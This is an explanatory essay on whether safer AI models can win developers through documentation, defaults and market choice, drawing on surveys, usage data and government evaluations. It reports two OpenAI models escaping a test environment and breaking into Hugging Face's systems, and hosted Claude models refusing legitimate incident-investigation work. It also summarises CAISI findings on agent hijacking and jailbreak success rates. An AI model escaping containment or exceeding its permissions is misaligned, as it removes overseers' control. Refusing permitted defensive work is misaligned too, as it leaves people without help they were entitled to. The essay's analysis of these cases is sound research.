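# Making the safest AI model the one developers prefer

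## How safety could spread through developers' choices

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through malfunction or misuse. Governments and companies often pursue it by banning a model, stopping exports of the chips that run it, or holding back a release. Safety can also spread through developers' choices. Most businesses that use AI build on a model that another organisation trained, and they have many to choose from. If the model with the better protections is also the one they would choose for commercial reasons, those protections spread with every sale and download without anyone having to forbid the alternatives.

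### Providers, developers and end users

A model provider is an organisation that trains and releases an AI model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Alibaba. A developer is a person or firm that builds an application on a model someone else trained, such as a travel agency that puts a chatbot on its website. An end user is a person who uses the application, such as a customer who types a question into the chatbot. Providers make similar distinctions in their own rules. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls developers "operators" and distinguishes them from users and from third parties, whose interests count although their instructions do not.

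*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a San Francisco meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, says developers are often the final link between safety policy and a working product. A provider can train a careful model and publish careful instructions, but the developer decides whether either reaches the customer.

Developers also have money at stake. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider sells several competing firms access to its model. The example is again a travel agency, whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about cancelling a booking. The agency, not the provider, then loses reputation or pays a penalty. Each firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data behind the chatbot,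 a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the extra cost from imperfect training, and β sets how fast that extra cost shrinks as data accumulates. More safety data always lowers the firm's cost, but by less each time.

The provider recovers part of this saving only by bargaining for a higher access fee. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore spend too little on safety, while competition generally pushes the downstream firms to spend more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The analysis is theoretical and covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. This limit matters because the mechanism gives a travel agency a reason to pay to avoid embarrassing itself, but no reason to pay to protect strangers who will never trace a harm back to it.

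### Hosted and open-weight models

Developers use a hosted model over the internet, while its provider keeps the weights, the numerical parameters that determine the model's output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, distinguishes open-weight from open-source models because most providers that publish weights don't release the training code and data.

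Open weights suit developers who want to adapt a model closely to a task or keep sensitive data on their own machines. These developers also have to do more of the work of adding safeguards themselves.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the weights | The provider controls the weights, though some providers sell limited further training | Anyone with the skill can train them away |
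| Filters on prompts and responses | The provider usually runs some | The developer has to add them |
| Monitoring for misuse | The provider can watch accounts and close them | Only whoever runs the copy can look |
| Repairing a flaw | The provider changes the model for everyone | Each developer decides whether to update |

When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models (train them further) to get past refusals, and that it would then have no way to revoke access. It added that some developers would need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. OpenAI called the document a model card and not a system card because other people would be building the systems.

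### Safeguards inside the model and around it

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harmful output or use. Some safeguards are built into a model's weights through training. Providers can remove hazardous text from the training data, as OpenAI did with biosecurity material for gpt-oss. They also reward the model for responses that human raters approve of and train it on sample attacks so that it learns to refuse them.

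Other safeguards are separate software or procedures around the model. A developer can filter prompts and responses, often with a guard model, a second model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The developer can also limit which files and websites an AI agent may touch, or require a person to approve risky actions. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. With an open-weight model, the safeguards around it are easier to lose than those in its weights, because a developer can drop a filter by not installing it, whereas training out a refusal takes deliberate work.

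A safe default is a protective setting that is on unless the developer turns it off, so developers who never change their settings keep the protection. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of its public rules for model behaviour, distinguishes hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Many of OpenAI's defaults concern tone or objectivity. OpenAI also stressed that these rules describe only the model, and that monitoring, enforcement of usage policies and other product features provide some of the protection.

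### What "safety" means to whom

People use the word "safety" for at least five properties, and a chatbot can have some without the others. The travel agency's chatbot refuses harmful requests if it declines to write a threatening letter to a hotel manager. It has good data security if an intruder cannot use it to reach the booking database. It respects privacy if customers control who sees their itineraries. It is reliable if it gives the correct cancellation terms every time. It avoids catastrophic misuse if nobody can get its help with making a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack.

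Published definitions of safety and security differ. Bengio and colleagues include harm from both misuse and malfunction under safety, and reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks. François and colleagues note that "security" is sometimes used to mean dealing with intentional misuse. They also argue that nobody can assure an AI system's safety without specifying its intended use, because schools and hospitals can accept different harms.

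How much a safety property influences developers' choices depends on who benefits from it. Reliability, privacy and data security protect the developer and its customers, so developers will look for them unprompted. Refusals mostly protect other people, and this is even more true of preventing catastrophic misuse. A survey in which developers rank "safety" highly is therefore weak evidence of demand for a model that refuses dangerous requests, unless they also said which kind of safety they meant.

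These properties can also conflict, as in a case described by Brookings, the Washington research institute. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff first turned to two hosted Claude models for help with the investigation, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated taking an attack apart to understand it the same as launching one. The company switched to Nvidia's version of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Refusals meant to prevent cyberattacks had made the hosted models worse at data security, and Anthropic lost the job as a result. Anthropic recognises the general problem. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and that excess caution carries risks as real as those of harmful output.

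### Attraction and restriction

Restriction spreads safety by denying access to models, chips or uses judged dangerous. Export controls on chips are one example, and a ban on open-weight models would be another. Anthropic's chief executive said during a July 2026 dispute that he did not support such a ban (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Attraction spreads safety by making the safer model the one developers would choose anyway.

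Anthropic's own strategy relies a good deal on attraction. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has worked hard to position Claude as the safer choice for enterprises, and Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as a source of influence over policy and industry norms. Attraction can also work without a provider's marketing. François and colleagues observe that where regulation is unsettled, developers often adopt safety measures because they fear for their reputation. They also describe lowering barriers as another powerful way to encourage adoption, alongside regulation. A free filter that takes ten minutes to install would be an example of attraction through lower barriers.

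For attraction to reduce harm, three things have to be true together:

1. Choice: developers pick the safer model over the alternatives.
2. Retention: they keep its safeguards in place once the application is running.
3. Prevention: those safeguards stop harm that would otherwise have occurred.

A failure at any one of these undoes the other two. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that technical safeguards in general, even effective ones, do not ensure safety on their own, because adoption and implementation vary.

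### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose developers run 10,000 deployments, and 30% of them use the safer model. Of those, 60% keep the safeguards on. Deployments with safeguards cause 0.5 incidents a year per 100. All other deployments, including those on the safer model whose developers switched the safeguards off, cause 2 per 100. The safer model's share then rises to 50%, and nothing else changes. Separately, 20 people set out to misuse AI, never pick the safer model, and cause 5 incidents each.

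| | Safer model at 30% | Safer model at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments with safeguards on | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| All other deployments | 8,200 | 7,000 |
| Incidents with safeguards on | 9 | 15 |
| Incidents in all other deployments | 164 | 140 |
| **Incidents from ordinary deployments** | **173** | **155** |
| Incidents from 20 deliberate misusers | 100 | 100 |
| **All incidents** | **273** | **255** |

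Incidents among ordinary deployments fall by 18, or about 10%, which is a small drop for a model that has gained 2,000 deployments. Yearly incidents from ordinary deployments are 200 − 150 × s × r, where s is the safer model's share and r is retention. Share and retention affect the total only through their product, so a gain in share prevents fewer incidents when retention is low. Raising retention from 60% to 100% while the share stays at 30% would also bring incidents down to 155, with no new developers. If retention instead fell to 36% as the share grew to 50%, incidents would remain at 173, and a provider could gain share in this way for years without preventing any additional incidents.

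The misusers' 100 incidents are the same in both columns because they choose a model for its lack of protection, so making the safer model cheaper or better documented gives them no reason to switch. Even if every ordinary deployment used the safer model with its safeguards on, there would still be 50 ordinary incidents in addition to those 100. Counting all incidents equally also makes attraction look more effective than it is, since one deliberate attack could do more damage than all the chatbot errors together.

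Some misuse falls outside that bottom group. François and colleagues separate misuse by people of low ability from attacks by skilled and motivated adversaries, and Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards from an open-weight model. Someone who tries a bad idea on whatever chatbot is at hand will meet the safeguards its developer kept, so attraction can affect what that person is able to do. The balance between the two approaches depends heavily on how many misusers are this casual, which is an empirical question.

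The example also shows what evidence each link would need. To show that developers choose a model for its safety, useful evidence would come from their choices between models that differ in safeguards but are otherwise similar, or from developers who switched models and had their reasons recorded at the time. Survey answers are weaker evidence than deployment decisions, and a rising market share is not enough, because a safer model may win on price or coding ability.

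Measuring retention requires counts from running applications, which download figures and licence terms don't provide. The provider of a hosted model can see some of its developers' settings. No one has an overall view of open-weight models, because the copies run on private machines. Researchers therefore have to ask developers or infer retention from the modified models that developers publish.

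Prevention is the hardest to establish, because developers who keep safeguards on are probably more careful in other ways too. Suppose that, in the example, these developers would have had only 1 incident per 100 deployments without safeguards, instead of 2. The safeguards then prevent 0.5 incidents per 100 instead of 1.5, and the gain from the larger market share shrinks from 18 incidents to 6. A fair test would compare similar deployments with and without the safeguard and count real incidents. It is uncertain how well refusal rates on a laboratory test can substitute for those counts. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how often AI causes harm remains limited for most risks.

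Providers and governments can try to strengthen these links through good documentation, safe default settings, safety tools released with models, licences with conditions on use, and legal or commercial rewards for safe deployment. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a narrower combination of model cards, use policies and licences.

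## What developers look for when they choose a model

Attraction works only if developers choose the safer model. Since 2025, researchers have surveyed developers several times about their choices, and the answers can be checked against public usage figures. Most of this evidence compares open-weight models with hosted ones, which is only a rough proxy for comparing less safe models with safer ones. Hosted models usually have more safeguards, but they also differ in price, quality and convenience.

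### What developers say they want

In May 2026 the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI functions to their applications. SlashData ran the survey for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open-weight models and 71% used hosted ones, which SlashData calls "open" and "closed". Half used both, 29% used only open-weight models and 21% used only hosted ones.

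Hosted models were ahead in production, where applications serve real users. Of the developers using hosted models, 63% had them in production, compared with 51% of those using open-weight models. Multiplying these rates by the share of respondents using each type gives about 45% of all respondents with a hosted model in production and 40% with an open-weight one. Production use matters more for safety than overall use, because a model on a developer's laptop can do the public little harm.

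SlashData's *Progression of how developers engage with AI*, an earlier survey, found lower shares. In the first quarter of 2026, 67% of professional developers who were building AI into applications used open-weight models and 51% used hosted ones. The full survey reached more than 11,500 people in 95 countries. Usage is unlikely to have risen by 12 and 20 points within a few months, so differences in sampling or wording probably explain much of the gap. In both surveys, more developers used open-weight models than hosted ones, though the share using hosted models had grown from 43% in the third quarter of 2024.

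When Mozilla first published the May results, it announced that cost and privacy were developers' top reasons for choosing a model. A SlashData analyst added that buyers were prioritising licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%). Mozilla's announcement gives no percentages for cost or privacy. It also omits the wording of the question and the list of possible answers, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether developers could have picked safety.

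SlashData listed developers' "main reasons for using open or open-source ML/AI models" among the topics of its mid-2024 survey. If the 2026 question was worded similarly, the 31% are people who had already chosen an open-weight model and were explaining why. Their interest in licences and ownership would then be unsurprising, and we could learn little from the figure about developers who chose a hosted model.

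Mozilla did publish every answer to a related question about the difficulties of using open-weight models in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). These percentages cover 1,411 developers in all regions.

| Difficulty | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or compute costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Ongoing maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
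| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty evaluating or comparing models | 18% |
| Difficulty fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Difficulty integrating into existing systems | 18% |
| Insufficient documentation or learning resources | 17% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

None of the options concerns harmful output, misuse or refusals. A developer who feared that a chatbot would help a fraudster could at best have chosen the answer on security, privacy and compliance, the same answer as a developer who feared a leak of customer records. The share choosing that answer ranged from 18% in Greater China to 39% in South Asia. The 18% who had trouble evaluating or comparing models also matter to whether safety attracts developers, because a developer who can't tell which model is safer can't reward its provider.

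Security worries look much more common in McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, a 2025 survey of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. McKinsey ran it with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Asked about open-source AI tools, 62% of respondents were concerned about cybersecurity, 54% about regulatory compliance and 50% about infringing intellectual property. The gap between 62% and Mozilla's 26% may come partly from asking managers as well as developers, and partly from asking about concerns rather than difficulties met in practice. All three concerns are about harm to the organisation itself. Still, 76% of respondents expected their organisations to use more open-source AI over the next several years.

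The 2026 AI Engineering Report comes closer to showing why developers choose a model. Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm, worked with the software companies Notion and Vercel to survey more than 1,000 engineers. Quality was by far the most important consideration, followed by agentic capabilities (how well the model carries out multi-step tasks with tools), then cost. Only 5% treated whether a model was open or closed as a primary consideration, and only 20% put reliability or uptime in their top three. Amplify reported no figure for safety as a reason to choose a model.

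The same engineers did care about controlling their agents. Among teams using agents, 89% let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier, but most still required a person in the loop. The two most common protections were human approval and withholding permissions, both of which developers set up themselves, outside the model. They may therefore want safety a good deal but not think of it as something to look for in the model.

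All of these sponsors have a stake in the subject. Mozilla urges firms to be "owners, not renters" of their AI, McKinsey advises companies on adopting it, and Amplify invests in start-ups. Their interests may have influenced the questions more than the answers, and they had little reason to ask how developers weigh harm to strangers.

A choice experiment would measure that directly. Researchers would show developers pairs of invented models and ask which one they would use. The models would differ in price p, task quality q and the share s of harmful requests they refuse. Suppose the choices fit a score

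V = a·q + b·s − c·p,

where a, b and c are the weights that best predict which model developers pick. Then b/c is the price increase that a typical developer would accept for one more percentage point of refusals. If b came out near zero, developers would be unwilling to pay for refusals at all. A good design would vary wrongful refusals of harmless requests separately, and also resistance to attacks on the developer's own data, because developers might pay for one kind of safety and not another. No experiment of this kind on developers appears to have been published.

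### What they use

Developers can use hundreds of models through OpenRouter, a marketplace whose public rankings show which ones they use most. The rankings count tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Mozilla found that eight of the top ten models in August were open-weight, and that seven of those eight came from China.

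American firms on OpenRouter also shifted toward Chinese models. Park, writing for the news site Forkast and citing a CNBC investigation, reports that these models accounted for 4.5% of the firms' tokens in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026, their share was at least 30% every week and peaked at 46%.

Price is the obvious explanation for developers' choices. Park lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5.00, about 36 times as much, though the two models are not equally capable. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, says the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73% when it moved to open-weight ones.

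But price doesn't fully explain developers' choices. Carey also cites a Linux Foundation analysis in which hosted models cost roughly six times as much per call as open-weight models of comparable performance, yet developers put hosted models into production more often. A market that accepts such a premium may have room for a safer model at a higher price, which is encouraging for attraction. However, the premium also pays for ready-made servers, technical support and audited data handling, and the usage figures don't separate these from safeguards.

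OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. *State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter's data published with the venture capital firm a16z, puts OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025 at just over 1 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's own service for developers averaged about 8.6 trillion a day that October. OpenRouter's rankings leave out firms that contract directly with OpenAI or run open-weight models on their own servers. People who sign up to a marketplace that makes switching easy are probably more sensitive to price than most. Because the rankings count tokens, a single agent reading a large codebase can outweigh thousands of short customer conversations.

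Carey reports that in February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads against 476 million. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, because a test server may fetch the same file every night without anyone using it, and a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

Spending figures miss such companies too. In a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that American firms were turning to Chinese open-weight models because of their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that much of this use was hard to track. Smalley (2026) reports in *US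 companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three firms used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

Chinese models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, yet neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees' chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, so they have a reason to emphasize the commercial appeal of Chinese ones. But their list of motives largely matches what engineers told Amplify, and neither includes safeguards.

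### Whether published faults put developers off

If developers valued safety highly, use of a model should fall, or at least grow more slowly, after a credible tester reports serious faults in it. The best case to examine is from 30 September 2025, when CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones.

CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get past refusals, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly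 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Hijacking, unlike a jailbreak, endangers the developer's own data and customers, so it should worry even developers who don't consider harm to people outside their business.

Developers still kept adopting DeepSeek's models. According to Mozilla's figures, DeepSeek's weekly requests on OpenRouter grew 12.6-fold between September 2025 and August 2026, while Google's tripled. On 3 August, DeepSeek took first place from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks.

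This growth rules out a collapse in demand, but the evaluation could still have had some effect. DeepSeek was already growing quickly, and CAISI counted a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads since January 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one of the tested models, V3.1, received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison. DeepSeek then released newer models, which developers may have judged on their own merits. Requests might have grown 15-fold without CAISI's report. Cautious firms may also have left while a larger number of price-conscious firms arrived.

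A researcher could use weekly data to compare use of DeepSeek's models shortly before and after 30 September with use of similar Chinese models that CAISI had not tested. If only DeepSeek's growth slowed, CAISI's evaluation would be a likely cause. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

The way the government presented the results may have weakened their effect. The Commerce Secretary introduced them as proof that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A developer could easily have taken this for trade promotion. CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. Judging by what happened next, many developers either didn't believe this or found that it didn't hold for their own work.

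Switching models can also be slow. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, IANS reports. A firm that learns of a fault after deployment must weigh that work against a risk that may never materialise, and it may prefer to add a filter. Published faults would then affect which model the firm buys next more than whether it keeps the current one, and the provider may have released a new model by then.

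CAISI published its next detailed findings on safeguards faster, but they gave developers a less clear signal. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 22 days after that Chinese model's release. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American hosted ones. It refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did.

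Z.ai had advertised the model's coding ability and published no results of its own on safeguards or agent security. If Z.ai had expected safeguards to win customers, it would probably have mentioned the model's good record against hijacking, so the omission is modest evidence that it didn't expect them to.

Because GLM-5.2 will build exploits, it could also appeal to security teams such as Hugging Face's, which used a version of the model to investigate the company's July break-in. Even a developer who read the assessment closely might therefore have become more inclined to use the model.

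Other official evaluations of Chinese models measure capability, so they are poor tests of demand for safety. In July 2026 CAISI (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute assessed how well Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could carry out cyberattacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. A low score makes the model less dangerous in an attacker's hands, but the score doesn't measure how readily it refuses to help, and a developer might see it as a sign of a weaker product. Similarly, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 put the American frontier about eight months ahead of the Chinese one, so if DeepSeek had then lost users, nobody could have attributed the loss to safety.

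### Large firms and small ones

The size of a firm makes a clear difference to what reaches production. SlashData broke down the May 2026 answers of 954 professional developers by the size of their organisation:

| | 2 to 50 employees | More than 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Users of hosted models who run them in production | 54% | 73% |
| Users of open-weight models who run them in production | 53% | 57% |

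At small firms the two kinds of model do equally well, so the whole advantage of hosted models comes from larger organisations. Security and compliance are a plausible reason. A large firm has more customer records to lose and attracts more attention from regulators, and its business customers often demand proof of how it handles data. The founder of a five-person company can choose a new model in an afternoon, but an employee of a large firm may need approval from its security and legal teams.

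Hosted services make that approval easier. Mozilla notes that they come with SOC 2 reports (independent audits of a company's data controls), support for HIPAA (the American law on health data) and zero data retention (a promise not to keep customers' prompts). A firm that runs an open-weight model itself has to produce equivalent evidence.

SlashData prefers another explanation, that open-weight models lack good tools for hosting, upgrading and maintenance. It argues that large firms would have overcome a lack of money or expertise. Mozilla compared developers who had stopped using open-weight models with those who still used them, and its results support SlashData. Both groups mentioned compliance about equally often, but those who had stopped were more likely to name operational problems. However, this comparison leaves out the firms where compliance mattered most, those whose lawyers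 blocked an open-weight model before anyone could use it. Large and small firms also differ in industry and in what they build, so the survey can't show how much of the gap is due to compliance.

Even a large firm that takes security seriously may not choose the model that is better at refusing harmful requests. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the House committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. DoorDash approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies could deal with the risk to their own data by controlling where the model runs, but that doesn't change how the model responds to a harmful request. Large firms are therefore likely to pay more than small ones for protections that an auditor or a customer can check, but to pay for resistance to misuse only where misuse could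 hurt them through a contract, a law or bad publicity.

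## Documentation and default settings

A developer who wants the safer of two models has to find out which one it is, and providers usually supply this information in a document called a model card. Providers' default settings, if chosen carefully, can also protect developers who never read the card. Only one experiment appears to have tested whether model cards attract users, and its results were mixed. The evidence that defaults change behaviour is stronger, although much of it comes from ordinary software security.

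### What a model card contains

A model card describes how a provider built and tested a model, what the model is for, and where it performs badly. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a format of one or two pages in nine sections. Most of the team worked at Google at the time.

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model, its version and its licence |
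| Intended use | The tasks and users the provider had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment or conditions that might affect performance |
| Metrics | How the provider measured performance, and why it chose those measures |
| Evaluation data | The data behind the test results |
| Training data | The data behind the model, where the provider can disclose it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
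| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable risks and steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything the other sections leave out |

Mitchell and colleagues emphasised reporting results separately for each group because a good average can hide a high error rate for one of them. For example, commercial face recognition systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and this was discovered only after the systems were in use.

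They also expected cards to influence the market. If cards became standard, developers could compare models before choosing one, and providers would have a reason to publish good results. A travel agency looking for a chatbot could check how often each model gives wrong legal advice. But this works only if the providers run comparable tests and the agency reads the results, believes them and is willing to give up something else for the better model.

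### How much cards tell developers about safety

Most model cards contain little about safety. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them had cards, though these models received 90.5% of all downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section, and most of those sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not intended for production.

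Later counts differ widely, partly because researchers measured different things. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automated tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found descriptions of technical limitations for 16.74% of them and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. It probably missed some, since it found no statement of intended use for any model, and such statements are not that rare. By contrast, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the 500 most downloaded models. Many of these fields contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of what the provider tested.

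The content of risk sections is more informative than their number. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reports that about 85% of the 64,116 model cards with risk-related sections had no substantive information about risk. Removing duplicates from the rest left only 2,672 cards.

Developers may not read the risk sections of documentation. In a design study for *RiskRAG* (2025), a tool that drafts risk reports, AI developers said they usually concentrated on the technical parts and often overlooked the parts about risk. They found the risk information useful when the researchers showed it to them. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) found something similar among people who write model cards. Their add-on, described in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, prompts data scientists to fill in a card, including its sections on ethics, while developing a model. In a lab study with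 16 participants, those who had the add-on thought more deliberately about ethical concerns.

### Whether better cards attract users

Liang and colleagues tested whether a good card increases a model's downloads. Their experiment had five steps:

1. They searched Hugging Face's 5,000 most downloaded models for ones created in 2021 or 2022 that had no card, or a card of 100 words or fewer.
2. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 of these models. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the average length was 597 words.
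3. They uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.
4. They randomly selected 92 similar models as controls and did not add cards to them.
5. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, dividing each model's figures by its own earlier average so that the most popular models would not dominate the result.

Downloads can rise or fall for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison of the 42 models would not be enough. Liang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change among the controls from the change among the models with new cards:

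Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

Y is a model's downloads relative to its earlier average. T is 1 for a model that received a card and 0 for a control. P is 1 after the upload and 0 before it. Y changed by β₂ for the controls and by β₂ + β₃ for the models with new cards, so β₃ is the estimated effect of the card. The estimate is sound only if Y would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new cards.

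| Batch | Change with new cards (95% interval) | Change among controls |
|---|---|---|
| 26 models | +2.2% (−1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) |
| 16 models | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) | No significant change |

The 29.0% is the rise among the 16 models (β₂ + β₃), not the estimated effect (β₃). The difference from the controls was still statistically significant (p = 0.01). For the batch of 26, β₃ was −0.2 percentage points, so there was no visible effect. Averaged over all 42 models, downloads rose by about 12%, but nearly all of that came from the smaller batch.

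Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the batch of 26. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the controls were exposed to the same holiday. With only 16 models in the successful batch, a few that happened to become popular that month could explain much of the gain. The experiment supports a modest effect at best, and nobody appears to have repeated it on a larger scale.

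*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), a much larger study, found a similar pattern among 66,909 models on Hugging Face, but it did not change any cards. The top 10% of models by downloads had cards with a median of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%. Their cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code.

The differences were small by the usual statistical standards. For card length, the effect size (Cliff's δ) was 0.296. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if length were unrelated to popularity.

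These results don't show that longer cards cause more downloads. A large company can afford both a good model and someone to document it, and its name attracts users whatever the card contains. Popularity can also improve documentation, because a provider with thousands of users will receive questions and add the answers to the card. Wu and colleagues did not control for some of these differences, such as the reputation of individual contributors, and do not present their results as causal.

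Neither study isolates the effect of safety information. The cards in the experiment also explained how to use the models, so the extra users may have come for those instructions. Wu and colleagues counted words, code blocks and links, but not sections on limitations or misuse. They found such content on 12 of the 18 popular cards they read more closely, but they read no unpopular cards for comparison. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* comes closest to a direct test. Across its 500 models, the number of governance-related keywords on a card explained less than 1% of the variation in downloads (R² < 0.01).

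An experiment could separate the effects of the two kinds of content by giving some model cards only instructions and code, and others the same material plus safety test results. Some of those results would have to be bad, to distinguish a response to safety from a preference for longer cards. Developers would be responding to safety if downloads rose after good results and fell after bad ones, but a rise in both cases would mean they just preferred longer cards.

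Until someone runs that experiment, the practical lesson for providers is to put safeguards in the parts of a model card that developers already use. Developers can easily skip a paragraph recommending a filter, but if the example code includes the filter, they get it when they copy the code.

### How defaults work

Defaults influence people in at least three ways. Changing a default takes effort, even if it only means searching through the settings. Many people never consider changing it. Others treat it as a recommendation from the provider, who they assume knows the product better than they do.

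*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with a total of 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for such a small intervention. The effect varied a lot between studies, and in two of them people moved away from the default. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as what they already had.

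Software developers are more willing than most people to change settings, particularly ones they care about. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, programs that write code and run commands for them. Only 27% usually kept the tool's default model, while 73% chose models according to the difficulty of the task. A provider therefore can't rely on developers to keep the default for a setting that affects their work every day.

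A rough rule is that a developer keeps a safeguard as long as

n × c < k + L

A developer's decision to keep a safeguard on depends on how often it interrupts them, how much of a burden each interruption is, how much effort it takes to switch the safeguard off, and how much they expect to lose without it. A filter that almost never blocks a legitimate customer may stay on for years. A permission request that takes five seconds and appears 100 times a day takes up more than eight minutes a day, and a single command may be enough to turn it off. The expected loss includes only harm to the developer, so a safeguard that protects strangers has to be less annoying if developers are to keep it on.

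Providers control four main kinds of default:

- **Example code.** Developers often start by copying it, so any filter or limit in the example has a good chance of reaching the finished application. This is one of the few defaults that the provider of an open-weight model still controls after release.
- **System prompts.** These are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its example code included a system prompt that told the model to be safe and honest. Within weeks Meta recommended removing it as the default, because the model was refusing harmless requests.
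- **Filters on hosted services.** The provider can run these on its own servers and decide who may switch them off. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for instance, has applied content filters by default and required customers to get approval before turning them off.
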